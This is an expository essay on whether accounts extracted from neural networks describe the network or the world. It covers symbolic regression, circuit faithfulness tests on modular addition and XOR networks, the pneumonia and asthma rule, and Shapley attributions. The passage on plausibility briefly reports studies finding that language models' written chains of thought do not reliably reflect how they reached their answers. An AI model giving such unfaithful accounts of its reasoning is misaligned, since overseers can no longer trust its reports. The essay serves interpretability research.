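# Explaining a neural network versus learning about the world: when an extracted account counts as theory

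## Accounts extracted from trained networks and what they can be about

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Scientists train such networks to predict how a protein folds, how the weather will develop or which patients have a disease. The predictions can be very good, but they don't explain how the network produced them. Researchers have therefore developed methods for analysing a trained network and stating something about it in a form people can read, such as an equation, a rule, a mechanism or a description of a feature. Such a statement is an *extracted account*. The network's *domain* is the part of the world that its training data come from, such as planets, cells or patients.

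Researchers often present extracted accounts as knowledge of the domain. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) observe that scientists who analyse a model generally know they are describing the model, yet often imply that the effects they find also hold in the world. This is easy to do because the same words can describe both the model and the world. For example, "the force falls off with the square of the distance" can describe either what a network computes from its inputs or how gravity behaves, and evidence for one claim need not be evidence for the other.

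### Training and held-out accuracy

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds them up, shifts the sums by constants and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The weights and shifts are the network's parameters, and even small networks have many. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, count 11,301 in a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output.

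Training finds values for these parameters. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers, and a loss function turns the errors into a single number, for instance the average squared difference between prediction and answer. Calculus then gives the direction in which to nudge every parameter so that the loss shrinks. The computer takes a small step that way and repeats the whole procedure many times:

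θ_new = θ_old − η ∇J(θ_old)

Here θ is the full set of parameters, J is the average loss on the training examples, ∇J gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The domain affects this procedure only through the examples. Two functions that give the same outputs on every example have the same loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Which one training produces then depends on the system's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favor some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

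A function with thousands of parameters can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. The standard precaution is to hold back part of the data during training and test the network on it afterwards. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the resulting score, the *empirical error*, from the *expected error* that researchers want to know. The empirical error is an average over the held-back examples, while the expected error is the average over endlessly many new cases from the same population. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data played no part in making the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and include enough examples.

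A good score on held-out data does not guarantee a good score on data from a different population. Suppose a team trains a network on scans from three hospitals and holds back a tenth of the scans for testing. A good score on that tenth suggests the network will do well on other scans from those three hospitals, but it may not do well on scans from a fourth. Those scans are *out-of-distribution data*, meaning data from conditions that the training data did not cover.

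### How researchers extract an account

Extraction methods exist because an account can't be read directly off a neural network's parameters, as it can with older statistical models. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example with the mathematics grades of Portuguese schoolchildren. A straight-line model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese, and its slope of 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades. A three-layer network that also uses all the other recorded attributes cuts the squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9. But a large weight in that network may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights, so no single parameter represents anything about the pupils.

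**Symbolic regression** is a search for a short formula that fits given numbers well. A typical program builds candidates from operations such as addition, division and powers, recombines the better ones, and scores each on accuracy and simplicity. Scientists can run this search directly on measurements. To get an account of a network, they run it on numbers from either the network's final outputs or a function inside it. For example, *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that collects input-output pairs from the trained inner functions, then looks for the simplest expressions that fit them.

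Fitting a formula to each of a network's inner functions separately makes hard searches feasible. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) consider a relationship built from two unknown functions, each of which requires a search through a billion formulas. Searching for both at once means 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned the two functions as separate parts, the searches can run one after the other, over two billion formulas in all. This works only if the network has separate parts that correspond to the pieces of the relationship, so someone has to choose the architecture with that in mind.

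The usual network for modeling systems of interacting objects is a **graph network**. For each linked pair of objects, an inner function uses both objects' properties to compute a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that arrive at each object. A second inner function uses that sum and the object's own properties to compute an update, such as the object's acceleration.

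The resemblance to Newtonian mechanics is plain: forces act between pairs, they add up, and the total determines how a body accelerates. Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles whose force laws they knew, then ran symbolic regression on the message function. For one simulation in three dimensions with an inverse-square force, the search returned

(0.021 Δx·m₂ − 0.077 Δy·m₂) / r³

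where Δx and Δy are components of the displacement between the particles, r is their distance and m₂ is a mass. A displacement divided by r³ shrinks as 1/r², so this has the expected form. The method did not always work. It tended to fail when nothing in the training pushed the messages to be compact, so that the information about the force lay spread over as many as a hundred numbers. *SymTorch* (2026) reports the same kind of recovery of known force laws with newer software, and extends it to networks trained on heat flow and travelling waves.

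**Attribution** scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) gives an example using an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A network had correctly recognised a conduction fault called right bundle branch block, and SHAP, a widely used attribution method, assigned most of the contribution to a delayed and broadened wave in one of the leads, which is a textbook sign of the condition. Such scores identify the inputs that mattered but don't show what the network did with them. Mengaldo also warns that the scores can be unreliable and need not be unique.

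A single unit inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce an example from an image network, where one unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the original network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, drawn from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing, but *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the technique as only partly separating what the units mix together.

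The features come without labels. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a network that predicts the structures of biological molecules, describes the usual way to assign them. A person or a language model compares inputs that activate a feature with inputs that do not, and proposes what the activating inputs have in common. The label is a conjecture, and it implies a prediction about which other inputs will activate the feature. That prediction is about the network, so confirming it would not show that the feature corresponds to anything that matters to a living cell.

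### The chain from domain to account

All these methods sit at the end of the same chain:

domain → data → network → account

Measurement takes a sample of the domain, usually under a limited range of conditions. Training turns the sample into a network, and analysis turns the network into an account. When the data come from a simulation, as in the particle example, the chain has an extra first link, since the simulation may depart from nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use a shorter chain that has no symbol for the data. In their chain, f is the true function that represents the phenomenon, which is the domain, h* is the trained network that approximates f, and g* is the explanation that approximates h*. They describe g* as a model of a model, one step further from the world than the network.

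An extracted account can be compared with both the network and the domain. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what the network computes, whether in its outputs or in its internal steps. Its *truth about the domain* is whether its claims about the domain are true, and these can be claims about association, cause or law.

People who extract accounts from networks differ in what they want to understand. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes "model understanding", which computer scientists tend to want, from "phenomenon understanding", which scientists in other fields want. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) seeks model understanding, with the network as the object of study and the domain as a secondary interest. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the steps inside a network.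 *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) instead seeks physical laws, and treats accurate prediction on held-out data as grounds for assuming that a network has acquired some general physical knowledge. Mengaldo also assumes, openly and from the start, that the network has learnt something useful about the phenomenon and that the analysis will reveal it.

### One network, one curve, four accounts

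A made-up case with a single input separates the two questions. Suppose the true relationship in some domain is y = x² for all x ≥ 0. A team trains a ReLU network on data only for x between 0 and 1, and the network fits the curve very closely in that range. Beyond x = 1, the network follows the curve's tangent at that point, the line y = 2x − 1. At x = 3, the true value is 9, but the network outputs 5.

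The straight line is what one should expect from such a network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks, under idealised training conditions, approach a linear function along any direction leading away from the origin. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths on non-linear functions and checked how straight the outputs were outside the training range. A straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and it set in almost at once. Quadratic functions were among those that the networks failed to extrapolate. (The exact slope of 2 is an assumption of the made-up case; the theorem promises a line without saying that it will be the tangent.)

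The result depends on the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem covers ReLU and does not automatically extend to the smoother activation functions in many current networks. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with squaring in place of ReLU extrapolated a quadratic correctly. So a network's output at x = 3 can depend on a design choice someone made before seeing any data.

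Now consider four accounts that a team might write down after analysing the ReLU network.

| Account | Value at x = 3 | Faithful to the network? | True of the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x² for x from 0 to 1, and no claim beyond | none | yes | yes |
| y = x² for every x from 0 upwards | 9 | no | yes |
| y = x² up to 1, then 2x − 1 | 5 | yes | no |
| y = x² up to 1, then 1 for ever after | 1 | no | no |

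The four coincide at every point from 0 to 1, so no amount of held-out data from that range can distinguish them, and neither can a comparison with the network's outputs over the same range. Even if a test on this range meets all of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for soundness and finds zero error, it cannot rule out any row of the table.

Outside the range, faithfulness and truth require different tests. Anyone who has the network can run it at x = 3, see 5, and conclude that "x² everywhere" is unfaithful to it. This is quick and needs no new data. To find out whether "x² everywhere" is true, someone has to measure y at x = 3. A team that only runs the network will throw out the right law or, worse, report the bend at x = 1 as a discovery about the domain.

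The network does not compute x² everywhere, but symbolic regression run on points between 0 and 1 would very likely return x² because the formula is short. The extension to x = 3 comes entirely from the search's bias toward short formulas, not from the network. That bias gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong one for a body falling through air. The distance the body falls grows roughly with the square of the time at first, then roughly in proportion to the time once drag has brought the body to a steady speed. Early data would yield the same short formula, but the network's straight line would be more accurate at later times.

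Even inside the range, "x²" is faithful only to the network's outputs. A ReLU network joins many short straight pieces rather than squaring x, so an account of its internal steps would have to describe those pieces.

Extraction procedures can shift an account from describing the network towards describing the domain. After Cranmer and colleagues replaced the inner functions of a graph network with formulas, they refitted the constants in those formulas to the original data so that small errors from the successive fits would not accumulate. This is sensible if the goal is a good formula for the domain. But where the new constants differ from the ones that best fit the network, the formula describes the network less exactly than before. If it then predicts well, that is evidence about the domain, and only indirectly about what the network had learned.

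An account can be true of its domain but limited, like the first row of the table, which only summarizes what happens between 0 and 1. People who call an extracted account a theory mean more than that, and four criteria bear on whether they are right. *Transfer to new regimes* requires the account to stay accurate under conditions that played no part in producing it, such as other masses, cell types or hospitals. *Successful prediction* requires the account to correctly state a fact that nobody used to build or select it. *Compression* requires that the account, together with the data it leaves unexplained, take fewer bits to write down than the data alone. *Independent experimental confirmation* requires an experiment on the domain itself whose result does not depend on the network or its data.

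## Faithfulness to the network

An account can match a network's answers without matching how the network reaches them. *Output faithfulness* is the degree to which the account and the network give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Mechanism faithfulness* is the degree to which the account's steps correspond to steps inside the network.

### Scoring the outputs

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and e(x) the account's. A common score compares the gap between them with the spread of the network's own outputs:

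output faithfulness = 1 − Σ(e(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − mean f)²

Both sums run over a chosen list of inputs, and mean f is the network's average output on that list. A score of 1 means the account reproduces the network's output for every input on the list. A score of 0 means it does no better than always predicting that average, and a worse account scores below 0.

Statisticians know this formula as R², the fraction of variance explained, and usually apply it to measurements. Putting the observed value y in place of f(x) turns it into a measure of accuracy:

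accuracy = 1 − Σ(e(x) − y)² / Σ(y − mean y)²

A bare "R² of 0.98" can therefore refer to either relation, and readers need to know which one the researchers computed.

Output faithfulness and accuracy can differ a lot. The made-up network follows x² up to x = 1 and the line 2x − 1 after that. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 it outputs 0, 1, 3 and 5, while the true values are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The account "x² everywhere" has an accuracy of 1 on these four points. Its squared differences from the network's outputs add up to 17, and the squared deviations of those outputs from their mean add up to 14.75, so its output faithfulness is 1 − 17/14.75, or −0.15. The account "x² up to 1, then 2x − 1" has an output faithfulness of 1 and an accuracy of 0.65.

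The faithfulness score also depends on the list of inputs, even when the account and the network stay the same. "x² everywhere" scores about 1 on any set of points between 0 and 1. On the points 0, 1 and 2 it scores 0.79, and adding x = 3 lowers the score to −0.15. With a thousand evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, plus x = 2 and x = 3, the score is 0.86.

Researchers who study language models have the same problem. They often explain a behavior by pointing to a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts that is supposed to produce it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change which circuit researchers find, and that an account can look faithful on the data used to find it but fail on other data.

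### Testing the steps

Networks with identical outputs can differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and track, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The smallest set of units that carried the odd-or-even information had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The rule "report whether the count is odd" has perfect output faithfulness to all 30 networks, so it can't describe how they differ.

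In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two grades behavioral and explanatory faithfulness. An account is explanatorily faithful over a set of data to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's *activations*, the numbers that the layer produces.

A match between values isn't enough to show that the network uses them, because later layers may not use a quantity that researchers can read off an earlier one. Researchers therefore intervene on the network and check whether its output changes as the account implies it should. In an *ablation*, they remove a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero. In an *interchange intervention*, they overwrite a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. For example, if a set of units carries "odd", then copying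 in "even" from another string should flip the network's answer.

### A worked test: addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) carried out such tests on a network small enough to analyse in full. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 60 and 70 give 17. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

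This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, and the network turned out to do it with rotations. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. It converts each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching identity for the sine.
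3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these values for five choices of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last step is needed because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), about 0.998. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so the sum puts the right answer well ahead.

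The network scores every candidate answer, giving about 1.4 million scores over all input pairs. A formula with one fitted coefficient per frequency explained 95 per cent of the variance in these scores, an output faithfulness of 0.95. For the intermediate step, the team chose ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, two for each frequency. The predicted sine or cosine of w(a+b) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in activity along each direction.

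The interventions came next. The loss here is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its confidence on the right answer, and would be about 4.7 if it guessed evenly among the 113 candidates.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
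| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove every frequency but the five from the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing, and keeping only those directions leaves its ability to add intact. This is strong evidence that the network uses these directions to add.

But the loss falls in two of the rows. The simplified network is better at addition than the original, and the five-term formula is better still, with about a fifth of the original's loss. Nanda and colleagues count these improvements as support for their account. The improvements do support the claim that everything outside the five frequencies is useless for adding, but the network computes that useless part too, and the formula is more accurate because it leaves it out. The most faithful account and the most accurate account are therefore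 not quite the same, even for one of the best-understood networks.

### How much a passed test is worth

The result of an ablation can depend on how the experimenter does it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. One possible reason is that a neuron's activation may rarely be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero disturbs the network in ways unrelated to the missing information. Faithfulness scores partly measure the researcher's method, since small choices of this kind strongly affect them, according to a survey by Miller and colleagues cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026).

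A wrong account can also pass testing. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied a harder task related to clock addition. The network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to give the reordering that results from doing one after the other. Two accounts of how such networks work already existed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had generalised the clock account, proposing that the network turns each reordering into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) had instead concluded that the network works by elimination. On their account, each unit tests a condition, such as whether the result moves object 2 to place 4, and if it doesn't, the unit raises the scores of all the reorderings that don't do so.

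Stander and colleagues supported the elimination account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for the account, though failing them would have been strong evidence against it.

They also used a stricter test, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had tried on another small task. The idea is that anyone who knows how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. A program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger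 than the possible deviation, the real network must be right too. With a better account, the proof covers a larger share of inputs and takes less time compared with checking them all.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. They proved nothing about any of them using the elimination account. With their own account, which adds structure that both earlier papers missed, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that exhaustive checking took. They could guarantee nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the account. However, a failed proof is weak evidence against an account, because turning an informal account into a proof involves judgement. Wu and colleagues grant that they may have been too pessimistic in translating the elimination account.

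The two older accounts, which had looked like rivals, turned out to be compatible but incomplete. Each had correctly described a property of the individual units, and the new account's description of how a unit responds to its inputs is logically equivalent to the two properties combined.

### Is there one account to find?

Not every disagreement has to end this way. Speaking of *the* mechanism of a network assumes that it has exactly one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption. They argue that a network that does well on new cases must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that the internal structure holding those regularities is an implicit explanation of what the network does. They call the ideal statement of this structure the network's *ur-explanation*. Explanatory faithfulness is then well defined, because an account has something definite to match.

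Their argument that there is such a thing borrows from the "no miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be miraculous if they were nowhere near true. They apply it twice:

- A network's accurate predictions on new data would be a miracle if its activations represented nothing. To represent a property, activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to induce a predictable mistake by patching in activations from another input.
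- An account that correctly predicts the activations at each layer, where those activations pass the test for representing something, would be a miracle if it did not come close to the ur-explanation.

They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and also unique.

The premises make it unlikely that a successful account has nothing to do with the network, but two different accounts could both succeed. A complete record of the network's own arithmetic also meets the definition trivially, since it matches every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this and set such records aside as neither concise nor illuminating. That seems right, but it makes brevity a second standard, and someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter account. They accept that this decision depends on the interpreter's purpose, and that interpreting a network always requires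 choosing how precise to be and how to measure that precision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and rejects the search for one true way to divide up a network. Biologists describe mechanisms at several levels without treating any of them as the real one, and on this view a good division of a network helps with prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

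The narrower definition still works despite all this. Once someone has chosen the inputs, the level of detail and the measure of distance, how closely an account matches the activations is a matter of fact. But several accounts may match equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". These use different intermediate quantities, so one would expect a network to follow at most one.

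The team searched this network in two directions. First they tested the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then found an average of 536 ways to read its units as logical operations that fitted the activations, or more than 45,000 in all. In the other direction, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions always had the effect that the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network. In further experiments, no network had just one circuit-based account, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

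Some of this abundance probably comes from the task, since XOR has only four possible inputs and it's easy to find a reading that fits all four. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same in large language models. It proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that many of them add up to nearly the same final value, and when the right answer has a clear lead, small differences in that value don't change the prediction.

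It is less clear whether such circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that structurally different circuits performed the same functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests one mechanism with several possible locations. *Explanation Multiplicity*, however, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

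So the meaning of "the account" depends on the case. If the rival circuits all do the same thing, it can mean the algorithm they share. If the rivals are incomplete, as with the reordering networks, it can mean the fuller account that contains them. In other cases, such as the XOR network, the claim "the network computes A and then B" should be weakened to "A and then B is one of the accounts that pass our tests". Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is a good way to choose between accounts, since it would be odd to dismiss a completely different algorithm because it needs one more unit. They suggest either using stricter tests that require an account to cover all of the network's internal states, or accepting several accounts and asking which are useful.

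The rival mechanisms agree about the network's outputs, so their existence does little harm to a formula for those outputs. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to present the intermediate steps as parts of nature, as Cranmer and colleagues do when they read forces off a graph network's messages. If several sets of intermediate quantities pass the same tests, the researchers are the ones choosing among them.

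### Plausible accounts

An account is *plausible* if an informed reader finds it convincing. Readers judge this by comparing the account with what they already believe, which they can do without looking at the network. Plausibility is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to think the network works the way the reader expects. Yet Wu and colleagues note that many interpretability papers rely on human intuition to judge interpretations. Méloux and colleagues add that people have a well-documented preference for a single coherent explanation. Someone who saw only one of the XOR network's 45,000 readings would have little reason to suspect there were others.

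Faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties of an account. A faithful account can seem implausible, since few people would guess that a network adds whole numbers using cosines. Language models often write out a plausible "chain of thought" that reads like the reasoning behind an answer, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies that found these texts do not reliably describe the process that produced the answer.

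Mengaldo's electrocardiogram is a harder case. The attribution scores highlighted a wave that is a textbook sign of the patient's condition, which makes the account very plausible. But a cardiologist would find it just as convincing if the network had relied on something else and the attribution method had highlighted that wave by mistake. A direct test would be to alter the wave in the recording and see whether the network's diagnosis changes.

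Plausibility is an especially poor test for discoveries. Accounts that agree with current knowledge seem more plausible, so an account of something new is at a disadvantage even if it is faithful to the network and true of the domain.

### A perfect score

If an account scores 1 for output faithfulness on every possible input, then e(x) equals f(x) everywhere, so the account has the same accuracy as the network and makes the same errors.

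A perfect score for mechanism faithfulness would also establish how the network gets its answers, but the domain may work differently. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds with the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These five frequencies are a fact about that trained network, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer them to others. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers trained on this task use from three to eight frequencies, and different training settings can produce a different mechanism.

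## Truth about the domain

The tests for faithfulness don't measure the domain, so a claim about the domain needs separate evidence. How much it needs depends on what is being claimed. "A falling barometer means a storm" is true as a claim that the two tend to happen together, but not as a claim about what causes storms or about how the atmosphere works everywhere.

### Association, cause and law

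An *association* is a pattern in a population as it stands. For example, storms are more frequent after the barometer has fallen, and knowing this is enough to decide whether to take a coat. An association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happens to have a certain value.

Changing a *cause* makes a difference to its effect. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, because the needle and the storm both depend on the air pressure. A causal claim concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x to a given value from outside the system.

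A *law* is a relation that holds across regimes, including ones that nobody sampled. The rule that pressure below 980 hectopascals signals a storm may work at the coast, but it fails in a mountain village where the pressure is always lower than that. Researchers therefore test a supposed law by changing the conditions. A causal claim can be true without being a law, for instance if a drug works only in the age group that took part in the trial.

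*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) compares the kinds of model that support such claims. A purely statistical model predicts new cases drawn under the same conditions as the old ones, but not what happens after an intervention or a change of conditions. A causal model can predict both. If it also has an equation for how each variable depends on its causes, it can answer counterfactual questions, which ask how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Physical models, usually sets of differential equations, do all of this and also give physical insight. But only the statistical model gets a plain "yes" under "learn from data" in the paper's comparison. A network trained on recorded examples is a statistical model in this sense, however large it is.

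People who write about extracted accounts often mean something stronger than association. Oh and Jin, for example, use the "structure" of a phenomenon to mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, and they exclude regularities that only help with prediction.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients.

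One of the competing methods produced readable rules, including one that assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

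Nobody extracted this rule from the neural networks. The team reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the networks must have learned it too. That is plausible, since they were fitted to the same data, but it is not a test of faithfulness. The team worried most that the networks might contain other such patterns that no one had spotted.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs, so that a reader can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than the four other methods they compared, and it again contained the asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues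 suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too.

Whether "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" is true depends on which claim the sentence makes.

| Claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| In these records, patients with asthma died less often | yes |
| Having asthma lowered a patient's risk, given how these hospitals treated asthmatics | yes, if the explanation from intensive care is right |
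| Asthma lowers the risk for patients who receive the same care | probably not |
| Pneumonia patients with asthma die less often, whatever hospitals do | no, if the explanation is right |

The claim in the second row is causal and may well be true. If asthma leads doctors to give better care, and better care saves lives, then asthma lowers the risk of death through that care. But the claim is useless for deciding whom to admit, because that decision changes the care. The hospitals needed to know the risk for an asthmatic who stays at home. None of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care, so no analysis of a model trained on them could have separated the effect of the disease from that of the treatment.

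Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term, or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either change should make the model slightly worse at predicting deaths among other patients from the same records. It is still the right change for admissions, because the original term accurately predicts deaths under existing care, which is the wrong quantity for deciding whom to admit. Caruana (2022) makes the same point in later slides. The unedited model suits health insurers, who presumably want to know how many patients will die under existing care, but it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

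The "probably not" in the table is less secure than the usual account suggests. In *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017) studied American hospital records of patients with pneumonia and two other common infections. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and deaths related to it were less common among those with asthma. They suggest that an immune system already on alert may clear bacteria faster. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compares patients with severe sepsis in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6 per cent of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, against 34.4 per cent of the 2,327 without asthma. Since all these patients were in intensive care, admission to it can't explain the difference. But these are raw death rates, and doctors may have admitted asthmatics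 at an earlier stage of illness.

Other evidence suggests that even the association doesn't hold everywhere. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over twelve years and found similar mortality with and without asthma. The asthmatics were on average nine years younger and arrived with less severe pneumonia, which might also explain lower mortality among asthmatics in other hospitals. With only 139 asthmatics, the study could not rule out a modest difference in either direction.

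An association can also be true of the records but not of the patients. In the 2015 model, the risk curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The recorded rate was zero for 91 per cent of the patients, apparently because whoever entered the data had treated all rates in that range as normal and coded them as zero, along with rates that nobody measured.

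### Sharing out credit between two inputs

Whether the asthma rule described the model or the world depended on how people read it. It can also depend on the formula that produces an account. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the *Shapley value*, the quantity on which the attribution method SHAP is based.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For attribution, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the network's output for one particular case and its average output. Imagine revealing the inputs of that case one at a time. After each step, v(S) is the output one should expect given the set S of inputs revealed so far. An input's score is the average change in v at the moment someone reveals it, taken over every possible order:

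φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders of the M inputs, and S is the set of inputs that come before i in each order.

The formula leaves open what to assume about the inputs that are still hidden. Researchers have used two versions:

- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Fix the known inputs and draw the hidden ones from the whole population, as if they had nothing to do with the known ones.
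- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Draw the hidden inputs only from cases that share the known values. Chen and colleagues call this version observational.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose it computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignores x₂. In the population, both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is x = (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

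| Inputs revealed | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is hidden. The interventional version draws x₁ from the whole population, where its mean is 0. The conditional version draws it from cases with x₂ = 1, where its mean is 0.8, because when two standard normal quantities have correlation ρ and one equals a, the mean of the other is ρa.

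There are two orders, x₁ before x₂ and x₂ before x₁, so each score is the average of two changes. The interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1
φ₂ = ½[(1 − 1) + (0 − 0)] = 0

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6
φ₂ = ½[(1 − 1) + (0.8 − 0)] = 0.4

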